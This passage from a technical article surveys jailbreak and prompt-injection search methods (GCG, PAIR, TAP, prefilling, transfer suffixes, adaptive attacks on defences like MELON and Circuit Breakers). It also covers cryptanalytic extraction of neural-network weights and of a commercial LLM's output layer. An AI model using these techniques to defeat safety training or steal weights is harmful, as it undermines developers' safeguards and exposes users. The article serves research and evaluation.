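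How an attacker uses the gradient matters as much as having it. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older methods that also had the weights, at making a model output an exact harmful string. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings. AutoPrompt, which is nearly the same but considers only one position per step, succeeded for 25%, and the other two, which use continuous relaxation, succeeded for none. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57%, 3% and zero.

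Jailbreaking the models was easier than making them produce exact strings. GCG succeeded on 99% of harmful requests on Vicuna and 56% on Llama-2 when it optimised a separate suffix for each request. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests at once worked on 98% of 100 new requests on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2.

### Searching with log-probabilities

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still run the trial-and-error part of GCG if the service returns log-probabilities. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used random search to find changes to a suffix that raised the log-probability of one target token, such as the first word of an agreeable reply, and restarted the search if necessary. They also wrote a prompt template by hand and sometimes adapted it to the model, so the jailbreaks were not due to the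 search alone.

Anthropic's Claude models did not return log-probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues still reached a 100% success rate on them, either with prompts transferred from elsewhere or by prefilling, in which the caller writes the first words of the model's reply. An attacker who can prefill writes the agreeable opening directly instead of searching for a prompt that produces it, as GCG does.

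Random edits also work on Jev, a commercial model from 2026 made by TypeSafe. Jev answers a developer's fixed question about a document, such as whether an email mentions a course, by returning a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first tried common prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the material a model processes. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 tests. They then ran an evolutionary search that added a short suffix to the document, made random word-level edits and kept the versions that most raised the probability of the wrong answer. The suffixes could not mention the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

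This search flipped 58 of 180 confident answers. Each search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes, because Jev replies in about 0.3 seconds and random edits take almost no time to generate. A suffix optimised on ten documents from a dataset flipped the answers for 43% of unseen documents, on average across datasets. One suffix found on scientific papers also flipped the answers for 90–100% of the documents in five datasets with different questions, without further queries. The search needed only probabilities to find a weakness that the model shows across many tasks.

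### Searching with text alone

When a service returns only text, the attacker no longer has a number that shows whether a failed prompt came close. PAIR, an attack from 2023, uses a second language model to write a prompt, read the target's reply and revise the prompt. A related attack, TAP, explores several lines of revision as a tree and prunes the weak ones. Both produce readable prompts, unlike GCG, whose suffixes usually look like gibberish.

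A third option is to train the attacker in advance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, used reinforcement learning to train a small network to replace a few words in a request. To save money, they trained it against Llama Guard, an open safety classifier that returns a confidence score, and hoped the edits would also work on chatbots. During attacks, the trained network averaged 17 to 34 queries per request, compared with 29 to 57 for PAIR. Llama Guard classified 11.5% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies as safe after the attack, compared with 28% after PAIR. The attack did worse than PAIR on the newer GPT-5.4-mini, where Llama Guard classified 92.6% of replies as safe, compared with 77.6% after PAIR.

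Chen and colleagues did not test the most advanced commercial models, because even a few harmful prompts could get their accounts banned. Bans also hinder attackers who lack the weights and use methods that learn from failed attempts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can make as many attempts as they need without being banned.

### Borrowing a suffix from another model

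Transfer avoids those failed attempts because the attacker searches on a surrogate model. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two Vicuna models, then on those two plus two models from Guanaco, another open family. They tested the suffixes on commercial chatbots of the time with 388 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
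|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With a suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Success with any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Transfer worked best on OpenAI's models, perhaps because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled those models. Success on other models peaked about halfway through optimisation and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates kept falling slowly, a sign that the suffix was fitting quirks of the surrogates. Liu and colleagues cite a later study of 13 open models, which found that such suffixes transferred poorly and inconsistently.

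An attacker can guide the search with a surrogate model's activations instead of its gradients. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 20,000 prompt injections on an open model and recorded its activations and whether each injection succeeded. They trained a small classifier on these records and used it to rate new prompts. The search then replaced one token at a time with a plausible alternative from the language model BERT. It usually accepted changes that improved the rating and sometimes accepted others, which helps a search avoid getting stuck. The resulting prompts were fluent, and the search never queried the target model.

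These prompts succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five target models, and 36.6% of the time on tasks not used in training. But two of the five targets were the surrogate models themselves, and two more were earlier releases from the same families. Only GPT-4o-mini was a closed model from another developer, so the average is weak evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar system.

### The attacks compared on the same models

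HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, tested many of these attacks on the same models, with the same 159 harmful requests and the same automatic judge. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reprints the HarmBench results for Llama-2 and Alibaba's Qwen models. These models are now old, but few later comparisons separate the kinds of access as clearly. The figures are percentage success rates.

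| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Fixed human-written jailbreaks | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 31.5 |
| PAIR, text only | 7.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 58.0 | 51.5 |
| AutoPrompt, gradients | 17.0 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 34.5 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 79.5 | 83.5 |
| GCG, one suffix for all requests | 20.0 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
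| GCG, transfer variant | 16.8 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 48.4 | 46.0 |

GCG with one suffix per request beat PAIR on all five models, by between 13 and 32 percentage points. AutoPrompt used the same gradients but led PAIR by less than ten points on four models and trailed it slightly on the fifth. The gradient therefore gave a large advantage only when combined with GCG's better search.

The transfer variant uses one suffix for every request, so the fair comparison is with the row above it. On the Qwen models, losing access to the target lowered the success rate by 25 to 30 points. On Llama-2 70B, the transferred suffix succeeded 15.2% of the time, against 5.5% for one optimised on the model itself, so access to the weights did not guarantee a better suffix. The choice of target also made more difference than the choice of attack. PAIR, which uses only text, succeeded more often on Qwen 7B than GCG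 did on any Llama-2 model.

### Adaptive attacks on defended models

The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which broke most of 12 published defences, chose for each defence the attack most likely to work and adapted it. All their attacks follow the same loop: propose some prompts, score them, keep the best and use them to propose more. The study used four versions of it:

- The gradient version was GCG.
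- In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model proposed prompts and its own weights were updated according to their scores. Those scores usually included the probability of the attacker's target text, so this version needed score access.
- In the search version, a language model rewrote promising earlier attempts after reading the target's replies and a mark out of ten from a second model. Against defences that use a separate detector, it also received the detector's confidence score.
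- In the human version, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | What it does | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | gradient | 96% |
| RPO | the same | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against prompt injection | search | 96% |
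| PIGuard | filters inputs with a detector | search | 71% |
| MELON | runs the task twice and compares the actions | search | 76% |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of a fixed set of known attacks, which shows how poorly such a set predicts the success of an attacker who adapts. Against MELON, the attack success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacking model had information about how the defence worked, but no access to weights. The search soon found injections that did nothing malicious in MELON's second run.

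Nasr and colleagues used gradient attacks against only one defence, RPO, where the attacks did slightly worse than reinforcement learning. A result on one defence is weak evidence, but the researchers also call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text.

On 29 scenarios that both the search attack and human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. This compares one search run with up to several hundred people. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contestants could watch the system respond and try again, unlike HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, which were a fixed list and had been among the weakest attacks.

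Gradients therefore gave automated suffix search a real advantage in 2023, but probably not a decisive one. The strongest later attacks depended more on feedback, repeated attempts and a capable person or language model to write the prompts. An attacker gains more from the weights by using them to edit the model, as in the earlier experiment on forgotten biology.

### Why success rates from different papers rarely match

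A test by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) seems to reverse HarmBench's ranking. They ran nine attacks on an undefended agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 requests from Zou and colleagues' AdvBench benchmark. GCG never succeeded, PAIR succeeded on 22% of requests and TAP on 40%. AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm and the model's probabilities, succeeded on 76%. GCG may have failed because the newer model resists gibberish suffixes, or because suffixes optimised on a bare model stop working when an agent's software surrounds them with other text, but we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

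Even results for the same attack on the same model disagree. On Llama-2 7B, Zou and colleagues found that GCG succeeded more often with one suffix for all requests (84%) than with a separate suffix for each request (56%). HarmBench found the opposite, with 20.0% for the shared suffix and 34.5% for separate ones. The two studies used different requests and judged success differently.

The choice of judge alone can change an attack's measured success rate. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed an early rule that counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 listed phrases, most of them typical of refusals. That rule counts nonsense as a success and a harmful answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure. Modern judges are models, and they also disagree. In the tests by Chen and colleagues on GPT-5.4-mini, PAIR succeeded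 on 22.4% of requests with Llama Guard as the judge and on 3.0% with OpenAI's moderation service. Their own attack succeeded on 7.4% with Llama Guard and 16.0% with the moderation service, so changing the judge also changed which attack scored higher.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If a prompt works 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Zou and colleagues' best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, and at least one of four suffixes worked on 46.9%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.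 The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual requests changed greatly, which affects how much an attacker gains by trying again.

Settings that seem unrelated to the attack can matter just as much. Llama-2 comes with a default system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that include safety guidelines. Arditi and colleagues' attack, which edits the model, succeeded 22.6% of the time on Llama-2 7B with this prompt and 79.9% without it. An attacker with the weights can always leave the prompt out, but a customer of a commercial service usually cannot.

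Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. That means fixing the kinds of request, the attacker's resources, the number of attempts and the definition of success in advance. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that papers on new search methods often change the model, the settings and the objective along with the method. Their toolkit holds the other three constant, and they used it to compare 14 methods with the same amount of computing.

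## Recovering a network's weights from its answers

Training a large network can cost millions of dollars, so an attacker may want its weights. If the network uses ReLUs, an attacker with enough time can work out the weights from its answers. Most research on this attack comes from cryptographers, who noticed that a ReLU network resembles a block cipher, a common kind of encryption algorithm. Both alternate secret linear steps with publicly known non-linear ones.

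The attacker has to be able to choose the inputs. Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that working from a fixed list of inputs and answers is hard even for a two-layer network with two hidden units and one output unit. Deciding whether any such network fits the list is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. The attacks below avoid this obstacle by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

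### The kink at an activation boundary

Suppose an attacker can see the exact output of a single-neuron network, f(x) = max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 4), but not its three parameters. The attacker keeps x2 at 0 and queries x1 = 0, 1, 3 and 4, which return 0, 0, 2 and 4. The output is flat at first and later rises by 2 for each unit of x1. The line through the last two points reaches zero at x1 = 2, so the slope changes at (2, 0). A query at (3, 1) returns 3, compared with 2 at (3, 0), so where the output is positive it also rises by 1 for each unit of x2.

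The gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (2, 1) at the activation boundary, so the neuron's weights are 2 and 1. The boundary also gives the bias b. It passes through (2, 0), where the pre-activation is zero, so 2·2 + 1·0 + b = 0 and b = −4.

In a larger network, other neurons also contribute to the gradient on both sides of the boundary. But only one neuron switches at the boundary, so subtracting the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other isolates that neuron's contribution. In the two-input network of the first section, crossing the line x1 + x2 = 4 changes the gradient of logit A from (2, −2) to (1, −3), a jump of (−1, −1). The gradient of logit B changes from (−1, 1) to (1, 3), a jump of (2, 2). Both jumps are multiples of (1, 1), the input weights of unit 2. The factors −1 and 2 are the weights from unit 2 to logits A and B.

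The attacker therefore learns the direction of the weights but not their scale. A positive factor does no harm, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output the same. A negative factor is a different matter, and the kink cannot rule it out. For any number z,

max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z).

With z = 2·x1 + x2 − 4, the neuron ReLU(−z) has weights (−2, −1) and bias 4, and it is on exactly where the original neuron, ReLU(z), is off. Crossing the boundary from z < 0 to z > 0 changes its gradient from (−2, −1) to (0, 0), the same jump of (2, 1) as the original. The two neurons' outputs differ by z, which is affine and has no kink. If the network has only one neuron, the output is flat where that neuron is off, so an attacker can tell the two apart. In a full network, the other neurons add an unknown affine function in each region. That function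 may or may not include z, so flatness no longer shows which side is off.

The kink reveals the neuron's weights and bias up to a factor of unknown sign. Researchers call this the neuron's signature. With one unknown sign per neuron, a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs.

An attacker cannot fully determine a network's weights from its answers, because the answers don't depend on the order of the neurons within a layer or on any neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The attacker therefore aims for functional equivalence, meaning a network that gives the same answers as the target for every input, even if its weights differ.

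### One layer at a time

The attack recovers a deep network from the input side:

1. Find many points that lie on activation boundaries.
2. Group the points by neuron.
3. Compute each neuron's signature from its group.
4. Work out each neuron's sign.
5. Use the recovered layer to calculate what the next layer receives, and repeat.

The activation boundaries of a deeper layer are bent in the network's input space but flat in the output space of the layer just before it. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can convert every input point into that layer's output and treat the second layer as if it were the first. They need the signs to do this, because without them they don't know which neurons are on and can't calculate the layer's output.

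Deeper layers also require more points. At any one input, many neurons in the previous layer are off and output zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that input about the weights connecting them to the deeper layer. The attacker needs enough different points that each neuron in the previous layer is on for at least one of them.

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov put this scheme into practice for attackers who see exact scores. The number of queries was polynomial, growing as a fixed power of the number of neurons, but they found the signs by trying every combination, which doubles the work with each extra neuron. Their largest examples had three hidden layers, with at most a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first.

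*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the exhaustive search for the neurons' signs, which determine the side of each neuron's activation boundary where it is on. At a point on the boundary, the attacker nudges the input in a direction that changes this neuron's pre-activation much more than the others', then nudges it the opposite way. The output tends to move more on the on side, because the ReLU blocks the neuron's change on the off side. Other neurons also react, so a single comparison can mislead, but 200 points per neuron were enough in most layers. In the first and last hidden layers, which have special structure, the attacker can find all the signs at once by solving linear equations.

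Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The test covered only the signs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normal Alignment* that it assumed the attacker already had the signatures of the layer under attack and a full copy of the layers before it.

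Complete extractions from scores came later, on smaller networks. In 2024 Foerster and colleagues combined the two steps on networks with at most 100 neurons in two hidden layers. A 2026 paper by Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues extended practical extraction to eight hidden layers, though its method could not recover some weights in the deeper layers.

### Bends in the decision boundary

An attacker with label-only access cannot see a kink in the scores, because the network returns "dog" on both sides of an activation boundary inside the "dog" region. Yi Chen and colleagues published the first label-only attack of this family in 2024, but it worked only on two-class classifiers and again searched through every combination of signs. The largest network they extracted had four hidden neurons.

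Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed that the shape of the decision boundary is enough. The decision boundary is flat inside each linear region and changes direction only where it crosses an activation boundary. In the two-input network, labels A and B meet along the line 3·x1 − 3·x2 = 1 while unit 2 is off, and along the line x2 = 11/6 while it is on. The lines join at about (2.17, 1.83), a point on unit 2's activation boundary, x1 + x2 = 4.

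To find such an intersection point, the attacker locates a point on the decision boundary by repeated halving, as in the label-only attacks on images. The attacker takes a small step sideways and searches again to find a second boundary point nearby, then follows the line through both points until the decision boundary bends away from it.

Next, the attacker measures the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, on each side of the bend. To do this, the attacker shifts one input slightly and searches for the change in another input that leads back to the boundary. The ratio of the two changes gives the ratio of two entries of the normal. The attacker repeats the search for every input, so attacking a network that takes larger images requires more searches.

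A single bend in the decision boundary is not enough to recover a neuron. With three inputs, the two flat pieces of the decision boundary meet along a line. The neuron's activation boundary is a plane containing that line, but it could be tilted at any angle around it. A bend elsewhere on the same plane gives a second line, and the two lines together determine the plane. With d inputs, each bend reveals d − 2 of the activation boundary's d − 1 dimensions. Two bends from different neurons together almost always span all d dimensions, while two from the same neuron leave one direction uncovered. An attacker can use this difference to group the bends by neuron, and the uncovered direction gives the neuron's signature.

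Labels also cannot reveal unit 1's activation boundary in the small network, although scores can. Unit 1 is on everywhere along the decision boundary, so its activation boundary never causes a bend in the decision boundary. An attacker can still copy every label without finding it, because removing unit 1's ReLU changes some logits but no label. Functional equivalence is also a looser goal in the label-only setting because adding the same function to every logit, or multiplying all logits by the same positive number, leaves every label unchanged.

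Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, which labelled 52% of test images correctly. On a 256-core machine, they recovered the signatures in about 16 hours and the signs in about 8.5 hours. However, they tested the steps separately and with help from inside the model:

- They computed gradients at the decision boundary from the weights, where a real attacker would have to measure them through queries.
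- They left out the time needed to group about a million points by neuron, which they put at weeks for a simple implementation.
- At each layer, they assumed a perfect copy of all the earlier ones.
- The sign test started from intersection points and normals that they already had.

The experiment is good evidence that the mathematics works on a network of this size, but it did not show that an outsider could carry out the attack.

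### Finding signs from labels

Without scores, the attacker cannot measure how much the output changes on each side of a neuron's activation boundary. Carlini and colleagues instead measured how far the attacker can move along the decision boundary, in each direction from an intersection point, before a neuron in a later layer switches and bends it again. On the side where the target neuron is on, it adds to the changes that reach later layers, so the next switch tends to come sooner.

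Suppose a step changes the target neuron's pre-activation by ε and that of each of the other d neurons in its layer by about ε/√d. The combined change is then roughly ε on the side where the target neuron is off and √(ε² + ε²), or about 1.4ε, on the side where it is on. In experiments, the ratio of the on-side change to the off-side change was closer to 1.2. The attacker compares the two sides at each intersection point and goes with the majority result.

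The number of votes needed depends on how often a single vote is right. If a vote is right with probability 1/2 + δ, then ln(1/α)/(2δ²) votes keep the probability of a chance result below α. For α = 1%, this means about 100 votes if each is right 65% of the time, over 900 at 55%, and over 2,500 at 53%.

Tang and colleagues found votes about that weak in a deeper network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. In layers 3 to 7, the walking method was right about 53% of the time. Some of its mistakes also ranked high in confidence. In layer 7, it got nine of the 64 signs wrong, one of which ranked 20th. Although the method runs in polynomial time, correcting its mistakes by trial and error can still require an exponential search. In this layer, an attacker would have to try all 2⁴⁵ combinations of the 45 signs ranked 20th or lower.

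Two papers from September 2026 avoid the walk by using the normals on either side of the bend, which the attacker has already measured. The on-side normal equals the off-side normal plus a multiple of the target neuron's weights, as seen from the input. In the two-input network, the normal is the gradient of the difference between logits A and B. It is (3, −3) where unit 2 is off and (0, −6) where it is on, and the second minus the first is −3 times (1, 1). If the attacker already has the signature (1, 1), its cosine with the first normal is 0 and with the second about −0.71. The second cosine is larger in absolute value, so unit 2 is on on that side.

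In a wide network, chance alignments blur this contrast, so the attacker averages over many points. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) estimates how many are needed. In a layer of d neurons, after a correction for directions in which many neurons' weights cluster, the cosine has a variance of about 2/d on the off side and 6/d on the on side. At each point, the attacker subtracts the off side's squared cosine from the on side's. This difference has a mean of 4/d and a standard deviation of √80/d. Over N points, the average difference is 0.45·√N standard errors above zero, so it takes 45 points to reach three standard errors.

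The method was tested on a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. With 50 points per neuron, it recovered 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5. The walking method got 337 right from the same points, though it needs many more than 50 per neuron to work well. In this test, the points, the signatures and the earlier layers had no measurement error. A further check, which tests whether each normal can be built from the weights of the neurons that are supposed to be on, corrected the last four signs.

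Tang and colleagues combine the same geometric fact with linear equations. They recovered all 512 signs of their eight-layer CIFAR-10 network and all 320 signs of an MNIST network with four hidden layers. The walking method, with the same equations and five times as many points, recovered 469 signs for CIFAR-10 and 296 for MNIST. These tests also started from known signatures and earlier layers. They measured the normals for MNIST with about 440 million label queries, but calculated those for CIFAR-10 from the weights.

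### Neurons that almost never switch

All these attacks need to find inputs at which each neuron switches on or off. In October 2025, Ito and colleagues argued that this requirement can make label-only extraction take exponential effort in deep networks, even though the 2024 paper has "polynomial time" in its title. They call a neuron persistent if it is on for practically every input, and dead if it is off for practically every input.

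If a neuron is off for a share p of random inputs, the chance that two random inputs put it in different states is 2p(1 − p). When p is one in a million, that happens for about one pair in 500,000. Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The smallest values of p in each layer fell exponentially with depth, and the number of intersection points they found for a neuron was roughly proportional to its chance of switching.

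An attacker can ignore a dead neuron because it contributes nothing to the output. Failing to recover a persistent neuron causes a problem, because it contributes all the time and the attacker describes the next layer using only the neurons recovered so far. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected the next layer to absorb a persistent neuron's nearly linear behaviour, and they found no persistent neurons in their trained networks.

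Ito and colleagues left one persistent neuron out of layer 9 and measured how much this damaged the recovery of layer 10. Using more points improved the signatures at first, but the error soon levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot change the target's width.

Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, recovers the missing neuron from the layer after it. Suppose a persistent neuron computes p = a + 2b + 50 from two activations a and b in the layer before. An ordinary neuron beside it outputs q, and a neuron in the next layer has pre-activation 3p − q − 200. Since the ReLU never changes p, substitution gives 3a + 6b − q − 50. The attacker can see a, b and q, so they can describe the next neuron's activation boundary in terms of all three. The recovered weights are a multiple of (3, 6, −1), and (3, 6) is proportional to the missing weights (1, 2). The missing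 sign and bias do not matter, because the copy leaves out the ReLU and the next layer's bias compensates.

When a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights, which are enough to reproduce the outputs as long as the neurons stay on. In tests on MNIST networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the space of recovered mixtures matched the true one to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸, assuming noise-free intersection points. The copied network fails on the rare inputs that switch one of these neurons off. If n persistent and m dead neurons each switch with probability at most ε, the copy is right with probability at least 1 − (n + m)·ε.

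The objection is more serious for deeper networks. The 2023 and 2024 experiments used networks with eight and four hidden layers, and the researchers rarely or never encountered persistent neurons. An attacker could not ignore these neurons in a network with 20 layers.

### A complete extraction from labels

In their 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues also ran the whole attack on trained networks using only label queries, which they describe as the first such demonstration. An updated version of the 2024 paper had already included a complete run, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its designers had made the weights in each layer orthogonal and adjusted the biases so that every neuron was on about half the time, which makes signs much easier to find.

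Running the steps in sequence caused problems that had not appeared when each step was tested separately. Some neurons in the previous layer were almost never on at the target neuron's activation boundary, so the weights connecting them to the target neuron stayed unknown. Ito and colleagues searched along the boundary for places where those neurons came on, and used cross-layer extraction when there were none. Points from a later layer's neuron could also pass the grouping test and produce a false signature. To catch false signatures, they predicted where else the supposed activation boundary should bend the decision boundary, and checked for bends there. The grouping test sometimes picked up the decision boundary itself, which they recognised because its direction matched the measured normals.

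The targets were four networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs.

| Network | Hidden layers | Label queries | Same label as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
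| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The last column comes from 100,000 inputs of random noise, so it does not directly measure agreement on digits or clothes. The copy lacks neurons that are almost never on for noise but might be on more often for real pictures. The weights of the recovered hidden neurons were very accurate, however, with every weight vector within 0.00001 of the original after scaling to length 1.

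The attack needed an enormous number of queries for such small networks. Each six-layer network has about 14,000 parameters and took 106 billion queries, or roughly 7.5 million per parameter. At a thousand queries a second, that would take more than three years. Collecting intersection points used nearly all of the queries, at about 265,000 per point. The new sign method needs no queries of its own, but it does not reduce the number needed to collect these points.

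### Faster grouping and convolutional networks

Carlini and colleagues did not include grouping the points in their timings. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) made this step practical. The older test compares every pair of points through a slow calculation on large matrices. The new method instead computes an approximate signature from the normals at each point. Two points from the same neuron give nearly parallel vectors, which a simple multiplication can detect. For 2,000 points, this reduced the grouping time from 847 hours to about a minute.

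Chen and colleagues used this improvement and a related test to recover signatures through label queries alone from an MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They extracted the first two layers and 26 neurons of the third. Extracting the second layer took 4.2 hours, compared with an estimated 1,479 hours for the older method.

They also carried out the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image, so the attacker can combine points from different neurons to recover the same weights. The attack recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic digit reader, in 12.7 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that could see the network's scores recovered the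 same layers with about 160 million queries, roughly one-thirteenth as many, though the methods also differ in other ways.

The next table sets out what the label-only experiments did through queries and what they left out or took from elsewhere.

| Target | Done through label queries alone | Left out, assumed or taken from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 hidden layers, 935,370 parameters (2024) | no complete step | gradients, grouping by neuron, earlier layers |
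| MNIST, 4 hidden layers of 64 (August 2026) | signatures in two layers and part of a third | signs |
| LeNet-5 (August 2026) | both convolutional layers | fully connected layers |
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers, 320 neurons (September 2026) | signs | signatures, earlier layers |
| CIFAR-10, 8 hidden layers of 64 (September 2026) | no complete step | normals, signatures, earlier layers |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 128 (September 2026) | no complete step | intersection points, signatures, earlier layers |
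| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 (September 2026) | the whole attack | nothing except the architecture |

### Why the method does not reach large transformers

The complete attack assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and the size of each. An attacker could learn this from a published architecture or a stolen design document. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

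The attacker must be able to submit any list of real numbers as input, including values that no photograph could contain, and to change them by tiny amounts, whereas a chatbot accepts only tokens. The network must also calculate precisely, because small errors in one recovered layer carry over into the next. The experiments used 64-bit arithmetic, while large language models usually run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A service that samples its replies at random would add noise to every search for a boundary.

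The network's architecture also limits the method. The method relies on finding sharp kinks, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that smooth activation functions have none. They also exclude skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Transformers use these connections in every block to form the residual stream. Attention would also keep a transformer from being affine within a region, even with ReLUs. Researchers have begun to adapt extraction to other activation functions, which may weaken the first barrier.

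Size is an obstacle as well. The complete label-only attack needed 106 billion queries for about 14,000 parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters in dozens of layers, where persistent neurons could make the attack even harder. The output layer of a language model is easier to attack because it only multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix.

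## Recovering the last layer of a commercial language model

In 2024, two research groups independently found that a paying customer could work out the output layer of a commercial language model by sending it ordinary requests. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started at the output, whereas the attacks on ReLU networks work forwards from the input. This let them ignore the parts that make transformers hard to copy. They recovered the output layers of two OpenAI models for less than $20.

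### Many tokens, few dimensions

A language model computes its logits as W·h, where h is the final hidden state and W is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A large model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand numbers in its hidden state, so its 100,000 logits can vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

Take a model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 1), and (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other logit vector is a combination of these two. The hidden state (2, 3), for example, gives

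2·(1, 0, 1, 1) + 3·(0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 5, −1).

If an attacker has the first two vectors and learns that a new prompt gives the first two tokens logits of 2 and 3, they can calculate that the other two logits are 5 and −1. Therefore, no prompt can make this model produce the logits (2, 3, 5, 0).

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. If the attacker makes each vector a column, the rank here stops growing at 2, however many prompts the attacker sends. In a real model, it stops at the size of the hidden state.

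Rounding errors make every vector slightly different from an exact combination of the others, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD splits the matrix Q of collected logits into a product U·Σ·Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. Each singular value measures how much the logits vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The values are large for directions that come from the hidden state and tiny for those that come from rounding. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, they drop sharply at almost exactly the 2,048th value.

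Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models. For five of them, the estimated hidden size was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden states varied in only 757 directions at its default precision.

The same calculation gives the weights up to an unknown invertible matrix G, because U·Σ = W·G. To see why G remains unknown, suppose the attacker had instead collected (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 2) from the four-token model. A matrix with these two columns can produce every output that W can. For example, 2.5 times the first column minus 0.5 times the second is again (2, 3, 5, −1). The attacker has the right set of possible outputs but describes the hidden state in different coordinates.

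More queries cannot fully remove this ambiguity, because rotating the hidden state throughout a transformer and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged. An attacker could at best narrow G down to a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues tested a method for doing this on a model with 14 million parameters, but considered it too slow for large models.

### Rebuilding the logits from log-probabilities

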